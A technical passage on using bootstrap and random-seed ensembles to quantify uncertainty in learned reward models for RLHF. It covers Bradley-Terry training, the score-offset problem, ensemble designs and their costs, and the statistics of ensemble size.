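# Bootstrap and seed-variation methods for quantifying uncertainty in learned reward functions

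## Learned reward functions and where their uncertainty comes from

A learned reward function is a model, usually a neural network, that developers fit to human judgements so that it can score an AI system's behaviour. It is useful where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a good summary or a helpful answer is no easier to define. Because the network is trained on a finite set of judgements and training is partly random, repeating the procedure produces a somewhat different function. Bootstrap methods retrain the network on datasets resampled from the original, to imitate collecting different data. Seed-variation methods retrain it on the same data with a different random seed, the number that starts the random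 number generator. Both use the disagreement among the retrained networks as a measure of how uncertain the learned reward is.

Training a system on a learned reward of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and most recent work on it concerns language models. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so no learned reward is needed. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such checks do not cover helpfulness, safety, tone or style, so learned rewards are still necessary for these qualities.

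### From comparisons to scores

The training data are comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two things than to grade one. In the control tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, lasting one to two seconds each, and picked the better one. With language models, the person reads a prompt and two responses. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred the second. A training comparison consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$, with no score for either response.

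A reward model assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers usually build one by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a new layer, the reward head. The rest of the network turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a vector $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B), and the head computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Training usually adjusts the weights of the whole network, not just those of the head.

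The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The score of a behaviour clip is the sum of the rewards at each step.

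Fitting the model means choosing weights that make the recorded choices probable. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss over $n$ comparisons, which training makes as small as it can:

$$L(r)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the sum, and one that it ranks wrongly by three points adds about 3.05. The loss depends only on differences between scores, and it covers only the comparisons in the dataset. Gleave and Irving (2022) note in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that there are usually many settings of the weights that make similar predictions on the training data but may disagree on new inputs.

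### What developers do with the scores

The system that produces the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to improve it with a reward model is best-of-n selection: draw $n$ responses to a prompt from the starting policy, score them all and return the one with the highest score. This needs no further training. It does change the distribution of responses, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the new policy $\pi$,

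$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n this divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. Several earlier papers had treated the formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs: its divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every single response is very improbable relative to the number of samples.

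The other main use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's own weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$. For any fixed reward, the optimal policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shows how an error in the reward affects the policy. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one response by a single point, the optimal policy gives that response $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000, times the weight it deserves relative to correctly scored alternatives. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction. Eisenstein,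 Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observe that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not directly address errors in the reward model. If optimisation goes on long enough, it can lead to overoptimisation, where a policy keeps gaining learned reward while its true quality falls.

A single reward model's scores don't show how much they would change if the model were trained again. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes using one reward model with 6 billion parameters for reinforcement learning on policies of every size. Each response got one score, with no estimate of this variation.

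### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the human labels, which more data would not remove. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. If opinion split 82 to 18 on every pair, labellers would agree at about that rate, and no reward model could predict individual labels with more than 82% accuracy, however many comparisons it was trained on.

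Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries has little evidence about how to score a summary of a news article. Training it on a few thousand comparisons of news summaries would reduce that uncertainty.

The variance of a label splits along the same line. Write $Y$ for the label (1 if the person prefers the first response, 0 otherwise) and $p_\theta$ for the probability that a reward model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $Y=1$. If $\theta$ varies over the plausible models, then

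$$\mathrm{Var}[Y]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big],$$

where the first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Take two reward models that both predict 50%. The epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term 0.25, so the models agree that the comparison is a toss-up. Now take two that predict 5% and 95%. Their average is again 50% and the total is again 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is now epistemic: each model is confident and at least one is badly wrong. A lone model that outputs 50% cannot separate these cases. Several models can, at least in principle.

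The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the reward is modelled. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats the reward of a response as a fixed number and puts all the randomness into the label, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Human labels are more complicated than this model assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators also differ in expertise, attention and values. Some of what looks like noise in a pooled dataset is therefore stable disagreement between people, and a model could predict part of it if its input included who labelled each pair.

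### What differs between two training runs

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task, and each model is a member. Members can differ in four ways.

- The comparisons. Another round of data collection would have brought other prompts and responses, and sometimes other labels for the same pair. The bootstrap imitates this by resampling the comparisons that exist.
- The initial weights of the reward head. The head is new, so it starts from random numbers, and since training usually adjusts the entire network, a different start for the head leads to different final weights in every layer.
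- The order of the data. Training goes through the comparisons in small batches, and each batch changes the weights that the next one finds.
- The pretraining seed. The language model underneath also began from random weights, long before anyone collected a preference.

Changing the random seed ordinarily changes both the initial weights and the data order. Most evidence about how much each contributes comes from related tasks. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports many repeated runs on four language-understanding datasets, in which the two contributed about equally to the variance in performance. None of those networks was a reward model, so the even split is only a rough guide here.

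Varying the pretraining seed takes much more compute, because each new seed requires pretraining another language model. Eisenstein and colleagues did this for small models, pretraining five copies of T5, Google's text-to-text language model, at each of three sizes. Pretraining covered less than one full pass through the text corpus, so a new seed changed which text a copy saw as well as its initial weights. They distinguish finetune ensembles, whose members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the seed for reward training, from pretrain ensembles, whose members start from separately pretrained models.

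For any given input, the members of a finetune ensemble start with the same vector $\phi(x,y)$, and reward training on a modest dataset may not move them far from it. If the shared representation leaves out some feature of a response, all the members are likely to miss it. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that disagreement in their ensembles only weakly predicted error. They suspected that the shared representation was the reason and proposed training several distinct language models. The repeated-training studies measure how much difference this makes. Changing the seed, however, leaves some things the same across all runs, such as the annotator pool, the annotators' instructions and the Bradley-Terry assumption.

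Researchers usually measure disagreement among ensemble members on an input by the standard deviation of their scores. They want to use it to choose which comparisons to label, since annotation is expensive and a comparison on which the members disagree ought to teach the model more than one on which they agree. They also want to use it to keep a policy from optimising unreliable scores.

### The offset

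The raw spread is flawed because the loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding any constant $C(x)$ to every score that a reward model gives to responses to the prompt $x$ leaves these differences unchanged, along with the predicted preferences and the loss. Training on comparisons therefore doesn't determine this constant, called the offset, and each member can end up with a different one.

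For a single reward model the offset is harmless. It changes neither the response that best-of-n picks nor the optimal policy in KL-penalised reinforcement learning. It becomes a problem when comparing scores across ensemble members. Suppose one member gives each response a score $s$ and another gives it $s+3$. The two predict identical preferences on every pair, but the sample standard deviation of their scores is $3/\sqrt{2}$, about 2.1, for every response. Someone who looked only at this spread would wrongly conclude that the ensemble was very uncertain.

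The offset can also move real disagreement from one response to another. Suppose the first member scores response A at 1 and response B at 2, while the second scores A at 4 and B at 2. The spread is 2.1 on A and zero on B, so A looks more uncertain. Subtracting 3 from both of the second member's scores changes none of its predictions, but now both members score A at 1, while they score B at 2 and −1. The spread is now zero on A and 2.1 on B. Offsets also affect order statistics. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the minimum or median over members is meaningless if each member has its own offset. The mean is safe for ranking responses to one prompt, because averaging the offsets adds the same constant to every response's score.

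One remedy is to measure the spread of score differences. In the example, the first member scores B 1 point higher than A and the second scores it 2 points lower, so the standard deviation of the differences is 2.1 whatever the offsets are. The offsets also don't affect the variance of the predicted preference probabilities, which Gleave and Irving used to select comparisons for labelling. Both measures suit any task that compares two responses.

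Reinforcement learning needs a score for one response at a time, and for that Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offset during training. They add a penalty on the squared sum of each pair's rewards, which in the notation used here makes the loss

$$L(r)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2,$$

with a small positive $\gamma$. A member that scores a pair at 1 and −1 pays nothing. One that scores the same pair at 4 and 2 pays $\gamma$ times 36, and it can get rid of the whole penalty by lowering both scores by 3, which leaves their difference alone. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, since without it the offsets inflate the standard deviations. The widely used TRL software library has a setting for a similar penalty, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

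The penalty acts only on the training pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the members stay aligned on new kinds of prompts or responses. Because comparisons leave the offset of the rewards undetermined, Christiano and colleagues normalised each member separately before averaging. This removes a constant offset from each member, but not one that varies by prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a finer correction, intended to stabilise reinforcement learning, that subtracts from each score the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Applying it to every member removes the prompt's offset exactly but requires scoring extra responses. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as ratings of toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free offset and need no correction.

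## How the ensembles are built and what they cost

The computing resources an ensemble needs depend mostly on how much of the network its members share. Below, $K$ is the number of members.

### Resampling the comparisons

To build a bootstrap ensemble from $n$ comparisons:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the dataset, record it and put it back. Do this $n$ times.
2. Copy the pretrained language model and attach a new reward head.
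3. Train the copy on the $n$ recorded comparisons. A comparison that came up twice counts twice in the loss.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $K$ reward models.

Because step 1 puts each comparison back, some come up several times and others never. A single draw misses a given comparison with probability $1-1/n$, so all $n$ draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.368.$$

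Each bootstrap member's training data includes about 63% of the distinct comparisons in the original dataset. About 37% of the original dataset appears exactly once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times. Gleave and Irving drew on a set of summary comparisons with 92,858 training examples, so an ordinary bootstrap member would see about 58,700 of them. Any two members would share about 40% of the dataset.

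Gleave and Irving used a variant that replaces the draws with coin tosses:

1. For each comparison and each member, toss a fair coin. Give the comparison a weight of 2 on heads and 0 on tails.
2. Multiply the comparison's term in that member's loss by the weight.
3. Keep the same weight whenever training returns to that comparison.

The two schemes disturb the loss by nearly the same amount. In the ordinary bootstrap, the number of times a comparison appears has mean 1 and variance $1-1/n$, while the coin-toss weight has mean 1 and variance 1. With the coin toss, each member trains on half of the distinct comparisons instead of 63%. But it doesn't require knowing $n$ in advance, which helps when labels arrive in batches. Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the weights changed on every pass through the data, each comparison's average weight would approach 1 for every member, and after enough passes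 the members would effectively have trained on the same dataset.

Either way, each member learns from less distinct data than a single reward model would, so individual members tend to be somewhat less accurate.

### Changing the seed or the pretrained model

Seed variation keeps the whole dataset for every member:

1. Choose a new random seed.
2. Copy the pretrained language model and use the seed to draw the initial weights of a new reward head.
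3. Use the seed to shuffle the comparisons into batches, and train on all of them.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $K$ reward models.

The result is a finetune ensemble, the easiest kind to make because a developer can run an existing training script $K$ times. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built one with three members of 8 billion parameters each. They call the method a "bootstrap ensemble", but readers can't tell from the name alone whether the data was resampled. The differences they list between members are the random seed, the initial weights of the head and the mini-batches, which this report calls seed variation.

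A pretrain ensemble moves the change further back:

1. Pretrain $K$ language models, each with its own seed.
2. Attach a new reward head to each one.
3. Train each on the same comparisons.

Gleave and Irving suggested replacing one large language model with several smaller ones to make the ensemble members less alike. They saw a trade-off, since finetuning needs few comparisons because the network stays close to the pretrained model.

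Developers can also combine methods. Gleave and Irving gave each member both a new random head and its own coin-toss weights. The spread of such an ensemble mixes the effects of data and seed, and nothing in the $K$ scores separates them. A grid of runs can:

1. Draw several bootstrap datasets, say five.
2. Train several seeds on each, say five again, for 25 runs in all.
3. For a given input, compute the variance of the scores among seeds that share a dataset, and average it over the datasets. This estimates the effect of the seed.
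4. Compute the variance of the five dataset averages and subtract a fifth of the seed variance. This estimates the effect of resampling.

The subtraction is necessary because an average over only five seeds still contains some seed noise.

### Measuring the disagreement

The usual measure is the sample standard deviation. If member $k$ gives a response the score $r_k(x,y)$ and the mean over members is $\bar r(x,y)$, the spread is

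$$s(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

The divisor is $K-1$ because deviations from the members' own mean are smaller on average than deviations from the true mean. With three members, dividing by $K$ would understate the variance by a third.

For a comparison of two responses, each member gives a win probability $p_k=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$, and the sample variance of these $K$ probabilities measures disagreement about the preference. Score disagreement that hardly affects the predicted preference adds little to this variance. Suppose two members put the first response ahead by 4 and 6 points. Their win probabilities are 98.2% and 99.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If they put it ahead by 0 and 2 points instead, the probabilities are 50% and 88%, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The standard deviation of the score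 differences is 1.4 in both cases. Win probabilities are suitable for choosing which comparisons to label, because labeling a comparison with an almost certain answer adds little information, but they are less suitable for reinforcement learning, where a two-point difference in score matters however large the lead is.

Lou and colleagues use the largest gap between any two members,

$$u(x,y)=\max_{i,j}\big(r_i(x,y)-r_j(x,y)\big).$$

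The gap between the highest and lowest scores depends only on the two most extreme members and grows with the size of the ensemble. For independent Gaussian scores, the expected gap is about 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 3.1 with ten, so a cut-off chosen for one ensemble size doesn't carry over to another. Offsets between members can also inflate the gap, but not for Lou and colleagues, because they trained on ratings of single responses for attributes such as helpfulness.

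Their ensemble members also predict a variance for each rating, as an estimate of the noise in human judgement. They also consider using the largest predicted variance in the ensemble, which is meant to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This measure doesn't depend on how much the members' scores differ, so it can be large even when they all agree.

Standard deviations can also yield bounds on a preference. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system for choosing which responses to compare, give each response a range of plausible scores, $\bar r\pm c\,s$, where $c$ is a positive constant. The upper bound on the probability that $y_1$ wins pairs the top of its range with the bottom of the range for $y_2$, and the lower bound does the reverse:

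$$\sigma\Big(\bar r(x,y_1)-\bar r(x,y_2)\pm c\,\big(s(x,y_1)+s(x,y_2)\big)\Big).$$

Adding the two spreads assumes the worst case, in which the errors on the two responses point in opposite directions. The resulting bounds are most misleading when members' scores differ by a constant offset. If one member scores two responses at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 4 and 5, both give the first response a 27% chance of winning, but with $c=1$ the bounds run from 0.5% to 96%. Both *ActiveUltraFeedback* and *RewardUQ*, which uses the same bounds, therefore include the centring penalty.

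### What full copies cost

Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the language model and $L$ the number in the reward head. An ensemble of $K$ separate reward models has $K(M+L)$ parameters, which is essentially $KM$ because $L$ is a few thousand and $M$ is in the billions.

Training an ensemble of $K$ reward models takes $K$ runs. A developer can do them one after another with the memory of a single run, or at the same time on $K$ sets of machines. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that training a reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, took 51 hours on four NVIDIA A40 graphics processors. At that rate, training ten full copies one after another on the same machine would take 510 hours, or about three weeks. Each copy takes up 9.34 GB on disk, so ten need about 93 GB.

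Memory becomes a harder constraint once the ensemble is in use. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model occupies about 14 GB, three occupy 42 GB and ten 140 GB. Best-of-n selection can load the members one at a time, with each scoring every response before the next replaces it in memory. Reinforcement learning needs fresh scores at every step, while the policy and its reference copy are also in memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run the standard reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with three full copies of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, because it would have had to load all three during training.

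Scoring time also grows with $K$, because every member scores every response. Picking the best of 200 responses takes 200 forward passes with one reward model and 600 with three.

Pretrain ensembles take far more compute than finetune ensembles. If a dataset has 50,000 comparisons with two responses each, and a prompt and response together come to 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), one pass through the data covers 50 million tokens. Pretraining on a trillion tokens covers 20,000 times as many, with about the same training compute per token. At that scale, adding one member to a pretrain ensemble would take as much compute as adding thousands to a finetune ensemble.

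### Members that share most of the network

Most cheaper constructions keep one copy of the language model, the backbone, and give each member a small set of parameters of its own.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the large weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. If a matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected matrix is $W+UV$, where $U$ has $d$ rows and only $q$ columns, and $V$ has $q$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d=4{,}096$ and $q=8$, the correction has 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in $W$, about 0.4%. The full set of corrections is called an adapter. Zhang and colleagues built their LoRA ensemble as follows:

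1. Attach $K$ reward heads to one language model and train the whole network on part of the preference data.
2. Give each member its own adapter, with random initial weights.
3. Train each member's adapter and head on the rest of the data, leaving the backbone fixed.

They added step 1 after finding that adapters alone performed poorly on a language model that had not been trained to predict rewards. If an adapter has $A$ parameters, the ensemble has $M+KL+KA$ parameters. This saves mostly memory, because an adapter changes the activations inside the network and each member therefore still needs its own pass through the language model to score a response. The members also all inherit any mistakes step 1 introduced into the backbone. *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of their computing demands, but tested small heads on a frozen backbone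 with models of up to 32 billion. Zhai and colleagues (2023) used LoRA ensembles to penalise uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning.

Small heads remove the repeated passes as well:

1. Train one reward model, or take an existing one, and freeze everything below its head.
2. Attach $K$ heads with different initial weights.
3. Train the heads on the preference data, minimising the sum of their losses.
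4. To score a response, run the backbone once to get the vector $\phi(x,y)$ and pass it to all $K$ heads.

The heads share no trainable parameters, so minimising the sum is equivalent to training each one separately. The ensemble has $M+KL$ parameters. Banerjee and colleagues used this design with ten heads on Gemma-2B. They trained a complete reward model until its loss reached 0.3, then kept its head, added nine more and froze the rest of the model. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters. The nine extra heads take up less than 0.1 MB, so the ensemble occupies the same 9.34 GB on disk as a single reward model. Training the base model took 51 hours and training the heads took another 7, for a total of 58 hours, compared with 510 for ten full copies.

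In principle, a developer could avoid even those 7 hours, because a frozen backbone always produces the same vector for the same response. The vectors can be computed once and stored. At 4,096 numbers per response and two bytes per number, the vectors for 92,858 comparisons would fill about 1.5 GB. The heads can then train without the language model, and giving each head its own bootstrap sample adds almost no computation.

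The drawback is that heads on one frozen backbone have little room to differ. For a linear head, the loss on fixed vectors is convex, so it has no separate valleys where different heads could settle. Heads that train long enough on the same comparisons approach the same lowest loss wherever they start. The gradient of the loss shows which differences survive:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\,\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

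where $p_i$ is the probability that the head gives to the recorded choice. Only differences between the two responses' vectors appear in it. If some part of the vector reflects the topic of the prompt and is identical for both responses, it cancels, and the weights on it stay near their random starting values. Each head therefore keeps its own offset. The same happens with features that rarely vary within the training pairs, which is useful, since the heads go on disagreeing about responses where those features matter. On features that vary often, reseeded heads converge even if the dataset is small and another sample would have led them elsewhere. Giving each head a bootstrap sample preserves that difference.

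How far the heads have trained also affects the spread. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs for 2,060 steps at a learning rate that declined from 0.00001. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a weight could have moved by roughly 0.01 in total. Common initialisation schemes give the weights in a layer of this size a typical magnitude between 0.01 and 0.02. If the nine added heads started that way, much of their disagreement may come from the random starting weights. Independent training runs would also have changed the layers that this design holds fixed, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as simulating ten independent reward models.

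Zhang and colleagues also tried unfreezing the backbone, so that the language model and all $K$ heads train together. This version has the same number of parameters, $M+KL$, and needs only one training run. They warn that sharing the language model may considerably limit the diversity of the ensemble members.

### Holding heads near their starting points

Melikidze and colleagues use heads that are small neural networks, not single linear layers, and add a penalty to keep them apart. If $\theta_k$ is the list of weights in head $k$ and $\theta_k^{\text{init}}$ is its random starting point, the penalty adds

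$$\lambda\,\big\|\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{init}}\big\|^2$$

to that head's loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. *RewardUQ* uses the same term, divided by the number of weights in the head. An ordinary weight penalty would pull every head towards zero and so towards the others. This one pulls each head towards a different point.

A case with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the data favour the value $\hat\theta$ and add $a(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$ to the loss, where $a$ is larger the more evidence there is. The best value for head $k$ is then

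$$\theta_k=\frac{a\,\hat\theta+\lambda\,\theta_k^{\text{init}}}{a+\lambda},$$

and the standard deviation across heads is $\lambda/(a+\lambda)$ times that of the starting points. When $a$ is nine times $\lambda$, a tenth of the original spread remains. When the data say nothing about the weight, $a$ is zero and all of it remains. The heads thus agree where there is evidence and disagree where there is none, however long they train.

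The developer partly controls the size of the spread, because it scales with the starting weights and depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the heads collapse onto one solution, and if it is too large, they fit the data badly. Melikidze and colleagues reduce the penalty exponentially as their system collects more comparisons, reasoning that the anchor is most relevant early, when gradients tend to be large.

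### Averaging the weights and other single-model methods

Ramé and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduce the cost of scoring in a different way. They train several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights to get one network:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k.$$

If the members' weights are averaged into a single model, scoring a response takes one pass and the memory of one reward model. For linear heads on the same frozen backbone, the averaged model reproduces the ensemble's mean score exactly, because $\bar\theta^\top\phi$ is the mean of the $\theta_k^\top\phi$. For complete networks the match is only approximate, and it relies on the members staying fairly close to a common starting point during training. Averaging the members of a pretrain ensemble would generally give a useless network, because separately pretrained models don't store the same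 features in the same weights.

The averaged network gives each response only one score, so weight averaging can substitute for an ensemble's mean but has no spread to show which scores are unreliable. Recovering the spread would require keeping and running all the original members, which removes the saving in inference compute. Weight averaging also still requires all $K$ training runs.

Some methods estimate uncertainty from a single trained model instead of an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout scores the same response several times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and measures how much the scores vary. A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the fitted weights, usually only those of the reward head, and uses that distribution to calculate the uncertainty of a score.

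The table sets out what each construction requires.

| Construction | Parameters to keep in memory | Training | Language-model passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | $K(M+L)$ | $K$ pretraining runs and $K$ reward-training runs | $K$ |
| Full copies, reseeded or bootstrapped | $K(M+L)$ | $K$ reward-training runs | $K$ |
| LoRA adapters | $M+KL+KA$ | One shared run, then $K$ adapter runs | $K$ |
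| Heads on a backbone that trains with them | $M+KL$ | One run | 1 |
| Heads on a frozen backbone | $M+KL$ | One run, then a short run for the heads | 1 |
| Averaged weights | $M+L$ | $K$ reward-training runs | 1, with no spread |

### A comparison of three designs

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of full copies, LoRA adapters and jointly trained heads. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, preference data and evaluation tools. The policy and the reward models all started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions. Each ensemble averaged the scores of its three members. GPT-4 judged the policy's answers against those of a GPT-3 baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran the best-of-n experiments ten times and the PPO experiments five times, with different seeds.

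The ensembles had consistently higher win rates than a single reward model. Full copies and LoRA adapters did best in best-of-n selection from 50, 100 or 200 responses, and LoRA adapters also did best with PPO, where full copies did not fit in memory. The adapters thus performed about as well as full copies while using a fraction of the memory, though the LoRA ensemble was also trained differently, with one preference dataset for the backbone and another for the adapters.

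Scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, are less decisive. The PPO policy trained with LoRA adapters averaged 4.35 ± 0.12, and the one trained with jointly trained heads averaged 4.20 ± 0.10. If those margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's plots, the gap is about one standard error of the difference and could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports a score of 4.16 ± 0.14 for an "Ens. of Single" model, its name for full copies, even though Zhang and colleagues write that they could not run PPO with full copies. The label may refer to a single reward model here, so the score can't be used to judge how full copies perform.

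These experiments mostly tested the mean score. Zhang and colleagues also tried a conservative score, $\bar r-c\,s$, which subtracts a multiple of the spread. It performed about as well as the mean alone, but the ensembles had only three members, so this is weak evidence about whether the spread is useful. In 2026, *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates directly and found no method that was best in every setting.

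### How many members are enough

A spread computed from a few members is itself a noisy estimate. Suppose the members' scores on an input are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the value that an unlimited number of members would reveal. Then $(K-1)s^2/\tau^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $K-1$ and variance $2(K-1)$. The relative error of $s^2$ is therefore $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Taking a square root roughly halves a small relative error, so

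$$\frac{\text{standard error of }s}{\tau}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}.$$

The next table gives this error for several ensemble sizes, with the range that contains the estimate 95% of the time.

| Members | Approximate relative error | 95% range of $s/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.16 to 1.92 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 42 | 11% | 0.78 to 1.22 |

Zhang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues both use three-member ensembles. At that size, the estimated standard deviation can be a sixth of the true value or nearly double it. Halving the error takes about four times as many members, and reducing it to 10% takes 51.

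Many uses only need to rank inputs by uncertainty, which is less demanding. Suppose one input has twice the true spread of another, and the members' deviations on the two are unrelated. An ensemble of three members would rank them in the wrong order 20% of the time, compared with 10% for five members and 2% for eleven. Mistakes are more common when the true spreads differ by less than a factor of two.

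Estimating the mean takes fewer members than estimating the spread. The mean's standard error is $\tau/\sqrt K$, so going from one reward model to three removes 42% of the random error in the score, while the estimated spread is still off by about half its value. That may be one reason small ensembles can improve a policy through their mean even when the conservative score adds nothing.

The formula covers only sampling error. Adding members brings the estimated spread closer to what the same construction would give with unlimited members, but even that spread leaves out uncertainty about anything the members share. A thousand linear heads on Gemma-2B would need about two million parameters and reduce the sampling error to 2%, but they would all use the same frozen backbone. Three full copies of the model can differ in every layer, but their sampling error is about 50%. Gleave and Irving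 trained ensembles of 3 to 42 members and extrapolated that thousands might be enough for adequate uncertainty estimates. To make ensembles that large practical, they suggested two methods they had not tried: finetuning only the bias terms of each network, or learning a function that turns random noise into a complete set of weights.

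## What statistical theory says resampling and reseeding estimate

Adding members makes the spread more precise, but what the spread estimates depends on what changes between runs. For resampling, the theory begins with Efron's *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), which addresses how to estimate the variation of a statistic across samples from an unknown distribution $F$ when only one sample of $n$ observations is available. The bootstrap treats the observed sample as if it were the whole population. The empirical distribution $\hat F$ gives each observation probability $1/n$, and resampling with replacement draws new samples from $\hat F$. The variation of the statistic across these samples estimates its variation across real samples from $F$.

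If the empirical distribution $\hat F$ equaled the true distribution $F$, the bootstrap's only error would come from the limited number of repetitions. For a reward model, the observations are comparisons, and the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is a convenient statistic because any constant added to both scores cancels. Efron's statistics were fixed functions of the data, but a neural reward model also depends on the random seed, so the theory needs a second source of variation.

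### Seed variance and data variance

Let $g(D,S)$ be the gap that a training run produces from dataset $D$ and seed $S$. The law of total variance splits its variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(g\mid D)\big]}_{V_{\text{seed}}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_S[g\mid D]\big)}_{V_{\text{data}}}.$$

$V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance among runs on the same dataset, averaged over the datasets a developer might have collected. $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance that would remain between datasets if the developer averaged over unlimited seeds on each one.

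A reseeded ensemble trains every member on the developer's dataset $D$. The variance among its members estimates $\mathrm{Var}_S(g\mid D)$, the seed variance for that dataset. Adding seeds makes this estimate more precise but gives no information about $V_{\text{data}}$, because the data never change.

A bootstrap ensemble with a fresh seed for each member varies both. Its variance estimates the same sum with resampled datasets $D^*$ in place of newly collected ones:

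$$\mathbb{E}_{D^*}\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(g\mid D^*)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{D^*}\big(\mathbb{E}_S[g\mid D^*]\big).$$

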